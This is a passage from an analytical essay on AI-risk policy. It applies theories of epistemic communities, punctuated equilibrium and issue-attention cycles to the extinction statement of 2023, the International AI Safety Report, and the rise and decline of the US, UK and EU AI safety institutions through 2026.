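These experts agree on the general goal of reducing the chance of catastrophe, but not on how to pursue it. Some want to halt the most advanced AI development until somebody finds a way to control it, while others want careful companies to stay ahead and use their models to automate safety research. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how deeply they disagree. Critics inside the field think the grant accelerated a dangerous technology. Its defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have gotten safety concerns heard there.

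It is also hard to say who belongs to the AI safety community. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares it to play-doh that takes the shape of whoever held it last. This is a problem for Haas's approach, because a scholar who can redraw the community's boundary can always find consensus by leaving out the people who disagree.

On balance, AI safety looks like a loose epistemic community whose members share strong values but only partly agree on how to explain the danger. It resembles the factions Adler describes more than the cohesive group Haas defines.

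### Twenty-two words

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, a specific proposal that readers could reject. The 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May said only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ...". It gave no probability, date, mechanism or policy.

The organisers deliberately chose the word "extinction" over "existential risk". In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, says that "existential risk" means different things to different people, so readers would have interpreted the statement differently. The organisers wanted to make clear that they did not mean an economic crash. Hendrycks added that many of those involved were also worried about other risks.

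Hundreds of people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; the California congressman Ted Lieu; and the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid. Bengio had called for a pause two months earlier, while Sam Altman's company, OpenAI, had no intention of pausing. If the statement had included any policy, one of the two would probably not have signed.

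The statement was very effective as a display of agreement. Once it appeared, officials could no longer dismiss extinction as the worry of a few eccentrics without explaining why two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, were wrong about their own field. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also put AI among dangers for which governments already have departments and budgets. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, read the statement out in her annual address to the European Parliament and called for a body of experts on AI like the one on climate change. Jenna Burrell of Data and Society, a research organisation critical of the extinction warnings, conceded that they had become "too loud to be ignored".

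But the signatories showed only limited agreement. By Haas's criteria, they showed that they shared a value and the belief that AI could conceivably cause extinction, but not that they agreed on how, how soon or what to do. The award's third winner, Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, called the doom-saying "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time". A list of signatures also leaves out everyone who read the statement and declined to sign.

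The word "extinction" made headlines, but the governments that met at Bletchley left it out of their declaration. The statement helped to put AI risk on the governmental agenda but did much less to get extinction risk onto it.

### An official account of the evidence

Ministers could accept that many experts were worried without knowing what the evidence was, so the governments at Bletchley backed an international report on it, with Bengio as chair. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated its advisory panel.

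The report can be read as an attempt to give AI safety what it most lacked, a standard of evidence that outsiders would accept. It summarised published research, covered fraud and bias as well as catastrophe, and recommended no policies. People who doubted the extinction warnings helped write it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was an obvious model, but governments approve that panel's summaries line by line, a slow process that commits them to the wording. The AI report was under its writers' full control, which made it more independent but also easier for a government to ignore, as France largely did at the Paris summit.

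The report recorded disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some thought it implausible in the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This summary was honest, but it left officials free to pick the view they liked. Haas had warned that leaders sometimes use technical advice to justify a policy of waiting and watching. The report was probably more useful on cyberattacks and biological weapons, where researchers could measure what models could do.

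### What the experts disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in eight years of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified the premises on which each pair first diverged.

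About 40% of these root disagreements were over cause and effect, 26% over forecasts, 19% over present facts and 11% over values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after the first serious failure.

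One podcast's guests are not a sample of the field, and the percentages count clashes between arguments, so they cannot show how many experts hold each view. The pattern still matters for Haas's theory, because his table groups people who share values but not causal beliefs with interest groups and social movements. AI experts taken together therefore do not form an epistemic community on this question, although a smaller group among them might. The finding is also hopeful in one respect, because evidence can settle disputes about causes and forecasts more easily than disputes about values, though it may not do so in time.

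### The rivalry with AI ethics

Other experts were competing for the same officials' attention. Schopmans (2026) argues in *The global governance of … what exactly?* that rival epistemic communities have fought over how to define AI as a subject for international rules. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes three camps: people who warn of an AI apocalypse, accelerationists who want to build faster, and critical scholars who focus on present harms such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias.

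Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly belong to the critical camp, had influence to lose when extinction took over the headlines in 2023. Campos and Schiff think AI ethics had been unusually successful for a new field, since government strategies on AI routinely included long sections on it. Burrell objected that the warnings of extinction skimmed over what was already happening and implied that nobody had yet suffered serious harm. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious" and that there was no more evidence for the threat than in 1950.

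The quarrel was also personal. Google had pushed out the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. When Hinton left Google to warn about AI, some of Gebru's supporters asked why he had said so little when she was forced out. Gebru had herself wanted a movement for "slow AI", but she and other ethics researchers attacked the call for a pause because it emphasized extinction.

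People who want to slow AI down may still oppose one another, because the reason for slowing down affects what a government does next. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts two meanings of "safety". Under one, governments limit the use of data, commission independent audits and deal with discrimination. Under the other, which California's vetoed bill of 2024 adopted, they try to stop a few very powerful models from causing mass casualties. A legislator could vote for "AI safety" in either sense and do nothing about the other. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take a more moderate line than some critics in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They accept that long-term risks are serious but think that talk of superintelligence weakens the analysis and gets in the way of good governance.

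Extinction partly crowded out other harms at Bletchley, because a two-day summit has room for only a few subjects and the organisers chose to focus on the most advanced models. The evidence suggests this did not happen elsewhere, since Swedish opinion pages and American state committees both gave more space to current harms than to extinction. Governments can divide work among many offices, so the two subjects probably compete most for the few events and speeches that involve a head of government.

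Many of the two sides' practical demands also overlap. Both have reason to support independent audits and rules against manipulation, and Campos and Schiff call ethics researchers much more natural allies for the safety community than AI companies are.

### A community, a movement or a lobby

Some critics deny that AI safety is a community of experts. Some of these critics call it a movement that a few rich donors paid for. Campos and Schiff repeat the complaint that the field is a "near-monoculture" and worry about its dependence on a handful of funders. Others argue that the warnings serve the AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and because established companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up.

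Frazier replies that the community includes people from many countries and professions, some of whom have much to lose from regulation. This weakens the charge that it is a narrow clique. The reply is less persuasive about the chief executives, who risked very little by signing a sentence that proposed no policy. People who gave up senior jobs to speak, as Hinton did in 2023 and others have since, are better evidence of sincerity.

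Outside funding doesn't show whether people are experts or campaigners either. The Air Force paid for much of RAND's work, but the ideas it produced still led towards limits on weapons. Haas mentions atmospheric scientists employed by companies who stood by their findings on the ozone layer against their employers' immediate interests. A more useful test is whether people change their minds when the evidence changes. The staff of Yudkowsky's institute did so in 2005, when they gave up the purpose he had founded it for. But their newer belief, that a superintelligence could kill everyone, is much harder to disprove before such a system exists, so Haas's test for telling experts from campaigners is difficult to apply here.

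The complaint about industry has some force when it comes to access. Campos and Schiff compare the friendships between safety researchers and AI developers to environmentalists socialising with oil executives, and suggest that these ties may make funders reluctant to support anything too hostile to the companies. The companies also know things about their models that nobody else does. The chief executives whom Sunak met in May 2023 were among the best-informed people a government could consult, but they were also people it might have to regulate.

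### Consensus or access

Haas's article supports two readings of how experts gain influence. Members of an epistemic community must agree on the essentials, but they may argue fiercely about the rest and need not convince their whole profession. Yet Haas also observes that when experts split into rival factions, politics tends to decide the issue more than its technical merits do. Officials' willingness to act on shared knowledge also depends on whether the people who hold it can "gain and exercise bureaucratic power".

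These points are consistent if consensus and access have different effects. The arms controllers had no consensus across their field, but they had seats on a White House committee, and the government chose their ideas over those of their rivals. Access was enough to shape American policy. The treaty still took until 1972, and it required the Soviet leadership to adopt a similar view.

Britain in 2023 looks like a case of access too, since safety researchers sat on the taskforce's advisory board. It is less clear that experts changed Sunak's mind, because he may have reached his own view and then appointed people who agreed with it. Haas's contributors tried to separate these possibilities by comparing a government's beliefs before and after experts became active, and by comparing countries with and without such a community. Doing the same for AI would require interviews and internal papers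 showing who advised whom before Britain announced the summit.

Experts can also easily lose their access to government when their field doesn't broadly agree with them. A leader who wants to hear that the danger is exaggerated can turn to LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, without rejecting expertise.

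## Punctuated equilibrium: long neglect, sudden attention and what it leaves behind

Experts who lose influence with a leader may still leave something behind, such as an office with its own staff, budget and legal duties. Such remnants are important in Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the observation that most policies barely change from year to year while a few change enormously, and that the same institutions produce both results.

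### Monopolies, images and venues

In quiet periods, a policy subsystem handles an issue out of the public eye. Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by one interest a policy monopoly. A monopoly needs an institution that people accept as responsible for the issue, and a policy image (a common public understanding, combining facts and emotional tone) that makes the arrangement look right. American nuclear power is one of their main cases. While people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, a small circle ran it with little interference. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage.

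An image can change quickly because people don't have to change their values first. An official may care about both economic growth and human rights but judge a policy mainly by one of them at a time. If a scandal draws attention to the other, the official may reverse the decision with the same values as before.

A new image attracts newcomers, who may take the issue to another venue, meaning another institution with authority over it. The United States has many venues, so a campaign that fails in Congress may succeed in a state legislature. Changing venue can also backfire. Groups defending immigrants' rights in Europe won cases in national courts, and their opponents then used the EU to weaken those victories.

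While a monopoly holds, it dampens pressure for change. Once it breaks, each change makes the next more likely. In the late 1960s, during serious unrest in American cities, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Coverage, concern and hearings then stopped moving together. Baumgartner and colleagues don't think anyone can say which of them caused the others.

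The trigger can be small. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to dropping grains of sand on a pile, where one more grain can start a landslide because of the grains already there. A burst of attention does not guarantee a new policy, but it often produces new institutions that tend to remain after the public and most politicians have turned to other issues.

### Why governments underreact and then overreact

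Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that governments rarely lack information. Agencies, scientists, companies and campaigners supply far more than anyone can use, so the difficulty is choosing what to act on. Subsystems filter out whatever their members consider irrelevant, as American farm policymakers once did with the environmental effects of pesticides. Hawking's and Musk's warnings were nearly absent from federal AI documents before 2021, which fits this description well.

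Acting on information also takes effort. Somebody has to notice a problem, interpret it and devise a solution, and then the solution has to get through committees, win majorities and avoid vetoes. Baumgartner and Jones call the combined resistance "friction".

An invented example shows the effect of friction. Every month a government receives signals about a problem, such as complaints or accident reports, and a higher number means a stronger signal. The government does nothing until the backlog reaches 4, then deals with all of it at once.

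| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New signal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Backlog before any action | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Government action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Without friction, the bottom row would match the row of signals. With friction, the government acts only in month 4, when the new signal is weak, and does nothing in month 6, when the signal is strongest. Its rule never changes, but it would seem panicked to someone who saw only month 4 and complacent to someone who saw only month 6.

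Passing a law requires more people to agree than holding a hearing does, so the threshold for laws should be higher. The theory therefore predicts that laws and budgets will change more abruptly than attention. Studies of the United States support this prediction, finding that hearings, newspaper coverage and bill introductions change more smoothly than lawmaking and spending.

### Kurtosis, and why the AI record is too short for it

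The usual test for punctuations uses kurtosis, a measure of how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is. Researchers collect the yearly percentage changes in something a government produces, usually spending. If the government adjusted smoothly to many unrelated developments, these changes would form a normal curve. Friction makes the peak taller and thinner and the tails heavier, because more of the changes are tiny or very large and fewer are moderate.

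To calculate kurtosis, one takes each value's distance from the average, raises it to the fourth power, averages the results and divides by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives extreme values heavy weight. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. In the example above, the monthly signals have a kurtosis of about 2.0 and the government's actions have a kurtosis of 4.2.

Many researchers now use a related measure, L-kurtosis, which depends less on a few extreme values and equals 0.123 for a normal curve. Baumgartner and Epp (2013), in *Explaining Punctuations*, analysed 3,581 yearly changes in categories of US federal spending between 1947 and 2009 and found an L-kurtosis of 0.571. Baumgartner and colleagues report the same general pattern in the budgets of Britain, Denmark, Germany, France, Belgium and Texas school districts.

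This kind of analysis is not yet possible for AI. Four years of counts, from 2022 to 2025, give only three year-on-year changes. The kurtosis of any three numbers that are not all equal is exactly 1.5, so it would be the same whether attention had risen gradually or suddenly. L-kurtosis needs at least four values, and even four would be far too few to be informative. Researchers could pool many countries, as budget researchers pool many spending categories, but they would first have to count attention to AI risk separately in each country. For now, one can only compare what happened with the theory's account of how punctuations occur.

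### Whether AI had a subsystem to disrupt

The classic punctuated equilibrium account begins with a policy monopoly, so it matters whether AI policy had one before 2023, or whether it had a subsystem at all. Political scientists tested this for Germany, using 1,035 statements about AI from two newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation. The statements were made between November 2017 and November 2019, roughly a year on either side of the country's first national AI strategy. For each statement, they recorded the policy problem that the speaker connected with AI and the type of solution.

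They reasoned that specialists in a mature subsystem have been arguing with one another for years, so the same problems and solutions should come up in every venue. In a new subsystem, people raise different problems and solutions without responding to one another.

In Germany, technology, commerce and education were prominent problems in all three venues, but each venue emphasised different solutions. Newspapers focused most on regulation and on action by companies and other private bodies. Members of parliament talked mostly about investment and about information and education, while the consultation combined information and education with regulation. Newspapers and parliament moved somewhat closer together after the strategy came out, as regulation became more important in both. The researchers concluded that German AI policy was closer to a nascent subsystem than a mature one. It could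 still develop into a policy field of its own or end up divided among existing ones such as health and labour.

Two years is a short period. A second coder checked the first one's work instead of coding independently, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed. The study also sorted problems into 21 standard policy areas, none of which is catastrophe, so it cannot show how often anybody brought up AI risk.

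If Germany was typical, AI had no policy monopoly like the one in nuclear power for critics to break in 2023. American AI policy before ChatGPT did have a dominant image, the one of innovation that Schiff found in federal documents, but a monopoly also needs an institution in charge. AI risk was probably neglected for so long less because a powerful group kept it off the agenda than because no one was responsible for it. In 2023, then, governments seem to have been founding a new policy field more than overturning an existing one. The theory allows for this, because Baumgartner and colleagues accept that a wave of enthusiasm, as well as one of criticism, can bring an issue to the top of government.

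### The new image

On the whole, the image of AI changed in 2023 in the way Baumgartner and Jones describe, although they did not study AI themselves. News stories increasingly treated AI as a source of danger, and the British government began to present its taskforce as a safety body.

AI's image changed less completely than nuclear power's had, because people began to see AI as dangerous but still saw it as a source of innovation. This helps to explain why governments could turn back towards innovation so easily. If officials had wanted both growth and safety all along, they could return their attention to growth without settling the argument about danger.

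By late 2026 the two competing images of AI shared a word, "superintelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that President Trump announced the new name while backing industry self-regulation and promising to preserve America's lead over China. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The White House uses it to describe an American achievement, so researchers who warn about superintelligence now have to compete with its use as a government slogan.

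### The move to the states

In 2023 AI risk moved up from science and trade ministries to presidents and prime ministers. In the United States it then also moved to the states, after Congress held many hearings without passing a law on the subject.

California was the obvious state to try because most of the leading American AI companies are based there. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced the safety-testing bill that the governor vetoed that September. Wiener then introduced a milder bill, which became the California disclosure law of September 2025. The law also requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

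Both states therefore acted when the White House had lost interest, much as one would expect from the theory. They acted on AI risk, though not specifically on extinction risk. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 did not deal with catastrophes at all. The states became an important venue for AI policy in general, but only a few became one for AI risk.

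Success in the states also led opponents to look for a higher venue, as it did in the European immigration cases. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the proposal. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The American order and the American institute

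President Biden's 2023 executive order gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks. The most important for AI risk was to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and share their safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter, but never completed it. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, he ordered officials to find and undo actions taken under it that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

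Some of the order's effects lasted. For example, federal agencies kept the chief AI officers that the Biden administration had required them to appoint. But these officials oversee the government's own use of AI and have little to do with the danger from the most powerful models.

The theory's idea of friction explains the order's short life quite well. A president can sign an order without asking Congress, and the next president can cancel it just as easily. But presidents need Congress to change a budget, and Congress has its own priorities. Baumgartner and Epp found that very large spending changes made up 10.12% of all changes in a president's first budget year and 10.04% in later years, so a new president made practically no difference.

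The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order. Kamala Harris announced it at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the Commerce Department placed it within its standards agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but kept its job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

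It now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

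Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since presidents have more reason to interfere with an office that matters more to them.

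The lack of published work makes it hard to know how much testing still goes on. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a similar problem with a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. The White House completed the framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

### The British institute

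Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept almost all of the work that mattered most to people worried about AI risk, though some of them took the new name as a sign of retreat. "Security" was a less politically risky word than "safety" to use with the Trump administration.

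The AI Security Institute is now a directorate of the science and technology ministry and still publishes. It recently found that the best open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This is useful for a government to know because a dangerous ability that one company can restrict today may be available to everybody within half a year.

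When AI risk regained attention in September 2026, ministers turned to the existing AI Security Institute. On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's newly appointed Vice-Chair, would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre joined the Cabinet Office in announcing new protective measures (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

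The money followed later that month. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the budget included an extra £120 million for the institute, more than the £100 million the original taskforce started with, and another £100 million for a laboratory to work on biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package first as a way to unlock opportunities "in every postcode", then to help British AI firms grow, and finally to keep the country safe. As in 2023, the same announcement combined images of AI as innovation and as danger.

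The institute still depends on ministers who value it and companies that cooperate. But after three years it has experienced staff and a reputation, which would make it harder to abolish than an executive order is to revoke.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to apply the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The law scheduled enforcement to start a year after developers' duties did, and this timetable continued while most governments were paying less attention to AI risk.

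Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them for that purpose, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Office also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblower reports, and companies that build on somebody else's model. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

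The Commission has been willing to talk about its strongest powers. At a press briefing on 11 September, a spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

There are good reasons to doubt how much the Office can do with these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff to examine models from some of the richest companies in the world (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission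 which national authority would be the single point of contact for the Act.

The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. These will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. The delay does not cover the rules on general-purpose models, which include those on AI risk. Lobbying over the cost of compliance is a more likely cause than the crowding-out that critics of the extinction warnings feared, since far more companies use AI to screen applicants than train frontier models.

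### A punctuation in attention or in policy

What a surge of attention leaves behind differs by government. In Washington, 2023 was a punctuation in attention to AI risk, but most of the policy that came with it disappeared. By the end of January 2025, no federal rule required developers to share safety test results, and the small testing centre that remained depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

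Britain is harder to judge. It created a new and fairly well-funded institution within months, which is abrupt by the standards of government, but placed no legal duty on anyone. Percentage growth in spending can't measure the change, because the budget started from zero. The institution meaningfully expanded what the government could find out about AI, but added very little to its power to compel companies.

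The EU's rules on general-purpose models come closest to a punctuation in policy. They went well beyond what member states had agreed before ChatGPT, and they created an authority that can impose large fines. Passing them meant overcoming a great deal of friction, which now also makes them difficult to repeal.

So 2023 was a punctuation in attention almost everywhere, but in policy mainly in Europe. A defender of the theory could object that it is too early to judge the United States. Perhaps 2023 only added to an American backlog that will produce a law later, as in the invented example, where nothing happens for three months while the backlog grows. That is possible, but it would be more convincing if somebody could say beforehand how large the backlog has to be. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that their theory cannot predict when a particular punctuation will happen or how it will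 turn out. It can predict the overall pattern of many changes, but that helps little with one country and one issue.

The theory also can't be used to judge whether governments overreacted in 2023. People who think extinction from AI is a fantasy will say they did, while those who think it likely will see another year of neglect, despite the summit.

### Whether governments simply responded to AI

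A simpler explanation is that AI itself changed abruptly and governments responded in proportion. In punctuated equilibrium theory, friction turns fairly steady information into sudden action, but some information is itself erratic. Baumgartner and Epp illustrate this with two American programmes. Between 1947 and 2009, spending on disaster relief and insurance had 26 very large changes, while spending on Social Security, which pays pensions, had none. The number of older Americans grows gradually, but hurricane damage varies greatly from year to year, so even a government that responded in proportion would have an erratic disaster budget.

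AI risks may emerge suddenly, like hurricanes, rather than build gradually, like pension problems. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared within four months of each other, and most officials had seen nothing like them. In the summer of 2026, models broke into real computer systems. On this view, both rises in attention were reasonable responses to new events.

It is hard to tell what governments were responding in proportion to. If it was the ability of AI models, attention should have kept rising in 2024 and 2025, because the models kept improving. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering, which did much better at mathematics and science. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Attention at the White House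 and the summits still fell.

If governments were responding to actual harm, that would explain the quiet years and the return of attention in 2026, but not the rise in 2023, when no disaster had occurred.

A more plausible version is that officials respond to surprise. ChatGPT surprised them, the improvements of the next two years were roughly what they had been told to expect, and the break-ins surprised them again. This is partly convincing, because a government that has already planned for rapid progress does not need a new summit every time a better model comes out. It could also reasonably relax a little if feared harms did not appear, as happened with some predictions about deepfakes in the 2024 elections.

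But surprise can't easily explain why governments moved in different directions. In early 2025 American, British and European officials could all see the same models and read the same International AI Safety Report. Within a few weeks the United States had revoked its order and Britain had renamed its institute, while the EU was preparing to bring its duties for developers into force on schedule. A new president in the United States and a legal timetable in the EU explain this divergence much better than anything that happened in AI. Differences in how governments weigh the same risk would explain why one always does more than another, but not why one cancelled its rules just as another was putting them into effect.

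Real advances in AI therefore probably explain a good part of when attention rose, and institutions explain more of what happened to that attention afterwards. Better evidence would have to come from officials themselves. Baumgartner and Epp say they know of no studies, in any policy area, that used interviews to establish which indicators governments rely on, and they call this probably the most significant gap in research on the causes of punctuations.

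## Why attention fell in 2024 and 2025

Governments can lose interest in a problem without solving it, as several did with AI risk in 2024 and 2025. Downs attributed such declines mainly to the public, while Kingdon listed reasons officials might lose interest even if the public stayed just as worried.

### How problems fade

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that most "crises" in American domestic life owe less to changes in real conditions than to a regular cycle of rising public interest and growing boredom. The cycle has five stages:

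1. Pre-problem: a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: people become alarmed, often after dramatic events, and feel confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and require large groups to give something up.
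4. Gradual decline: some people get discouraged, some avoid a thought that feels threatening, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually causing alarm.
5. Post-problem: the issue receives less attention, with occasional revivals, but the institutions founded to deal with it usually remain.

Solving a problem often takes more than money, because many problems come from arrangements that a lot of people like. Cars cause much of the smog in cities, for example, but millions of Americans want to keep driving. Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it was not exciting in itself.

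AI risk has most of these features. Hardly anyone has yet been hurt by a loss of control, while AI companies, their investors and many users benefit from rapid progress. AI is exciting, though, and companies keep it in the news by releasing new models. This can keep attention to AI high without raising attention to AI risk much. Downs also thought that conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed them, whereas the experts who raised the alarm about AI in 2023 expected the worst to come later.

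Kingdon's reasons why problems fade are more varied:

- The government acts on the problem, or officials feel they have dealt with it because they passed a law or made a decision.
- The government fails to act, and people stop spending time on a losing cause.
- The conditions that drew attention change, as when an indicator falls or a crisis ends.
- People get used to a condition or give it another label.
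- Other issues push it aside.
- Attention has its own fashions, and rapid growth in it cannot continue for ever.

Something on this list will fit almost any decline, since an issue can fade either because the government acted or because it didn't. The list is therefore more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them, which requires looking at when attention fell and in which countries.

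### What fell, and when

For most of 2024, the work begun at Bletchley continued much as planned. At the Seoul summit in May, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Other governments copied Britain's testing institute, and in November officials from several of them met in San Francisco as an international network. Opinio Juris counts seven institutes founded within about two years of the British one.

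Some people close to the work already thought that favourable conditions for AI safety policy were ending. Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* in early December, before Trump took office, that the policy window had proved too small for the ambitions of those who used it. California's governor had vetoed the safety-testing bill, Biden's order was in danger, and the EU's AI Act was unpopular in the countries that mattered most to European AI. France, the next summit's host, seemed to have made obstructing safety efforts a priority. Leicht named Britain as the exception.

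The Paris summit of February 2025 made the change obvious. Whittlestone suggests in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that the event's change of name, from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit", may best illustrate how far political interest had moved. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also suggested that large companies might be asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

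Britain and the United States then both refused to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but this is weak evidence that they held the same view. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security, a complaint that someone worried about AI risk could also have made.

R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts two Senate hearings. In May 2023 the Judiciary Committee discussed licences, audits and a new federal regulator. In May 2025 the Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", at which its chairman, Ted Cruz, and many colleagues treated beating China as a top priority. Sam Altman, who testified at both, asked for regulation in 2023 but said in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

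The analyst from R Street, a think tank that opposes broad regulation of AI, welcomed the change. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates it. The Commerce Committee is responsible for industry and would probably have held a friendlier hearing in any year. Republicans had also won control of the Senate between the two hearings, so they chose the title and most of the witnesses. Even so, Altman testified at both hearings, and his message changed.

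In Britain the change was later and smaller. Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but ministers had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025 and talked much more about growth and public services. After the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, its website replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes. Opinio Juris describes this as a shift away from AI safety, which is accurate if "safety" includes bias and harm to individuals. Attention to AI risk as such fell less, since the institute kept working on it.

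### Boredom and cost

Downs's theory is about the public, and there is very little evidence that the public got bored with AI risk in 2024. Legislators were certainly still interested in AI. R Street counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states, although few were about catastrophe.

The part of the theory about cost explains the fall better. Leicht points out that a law against future dangers creates burdens immediately, such as paperwork for companies, while any noticeable benefits come later, if at all. This is close to what Downs meant by realising the cost of progress, except that it was companies and officials who realised it, rather than ordinary voters.

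Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, complain that Downs never made clear whether people discover the costs of addressing a problem before or after the government responds. The timing matters a great deal, because a government that has already responded has agencies and programmes that do not disappear when interest declines. Europe passed its law before the loudest complaints about cost. In the United States, the complaints came before Congress had passed anything, so a new administration had little to repeal except an executive order.

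Downs also expected attention to decline so gradually that people would barely notice it beginning. This fits the mood Leicht reported in late 2024 fairly well, but it fits January 2025 poorly, because the White House reversed its policy in a day.

### The harm that did not come

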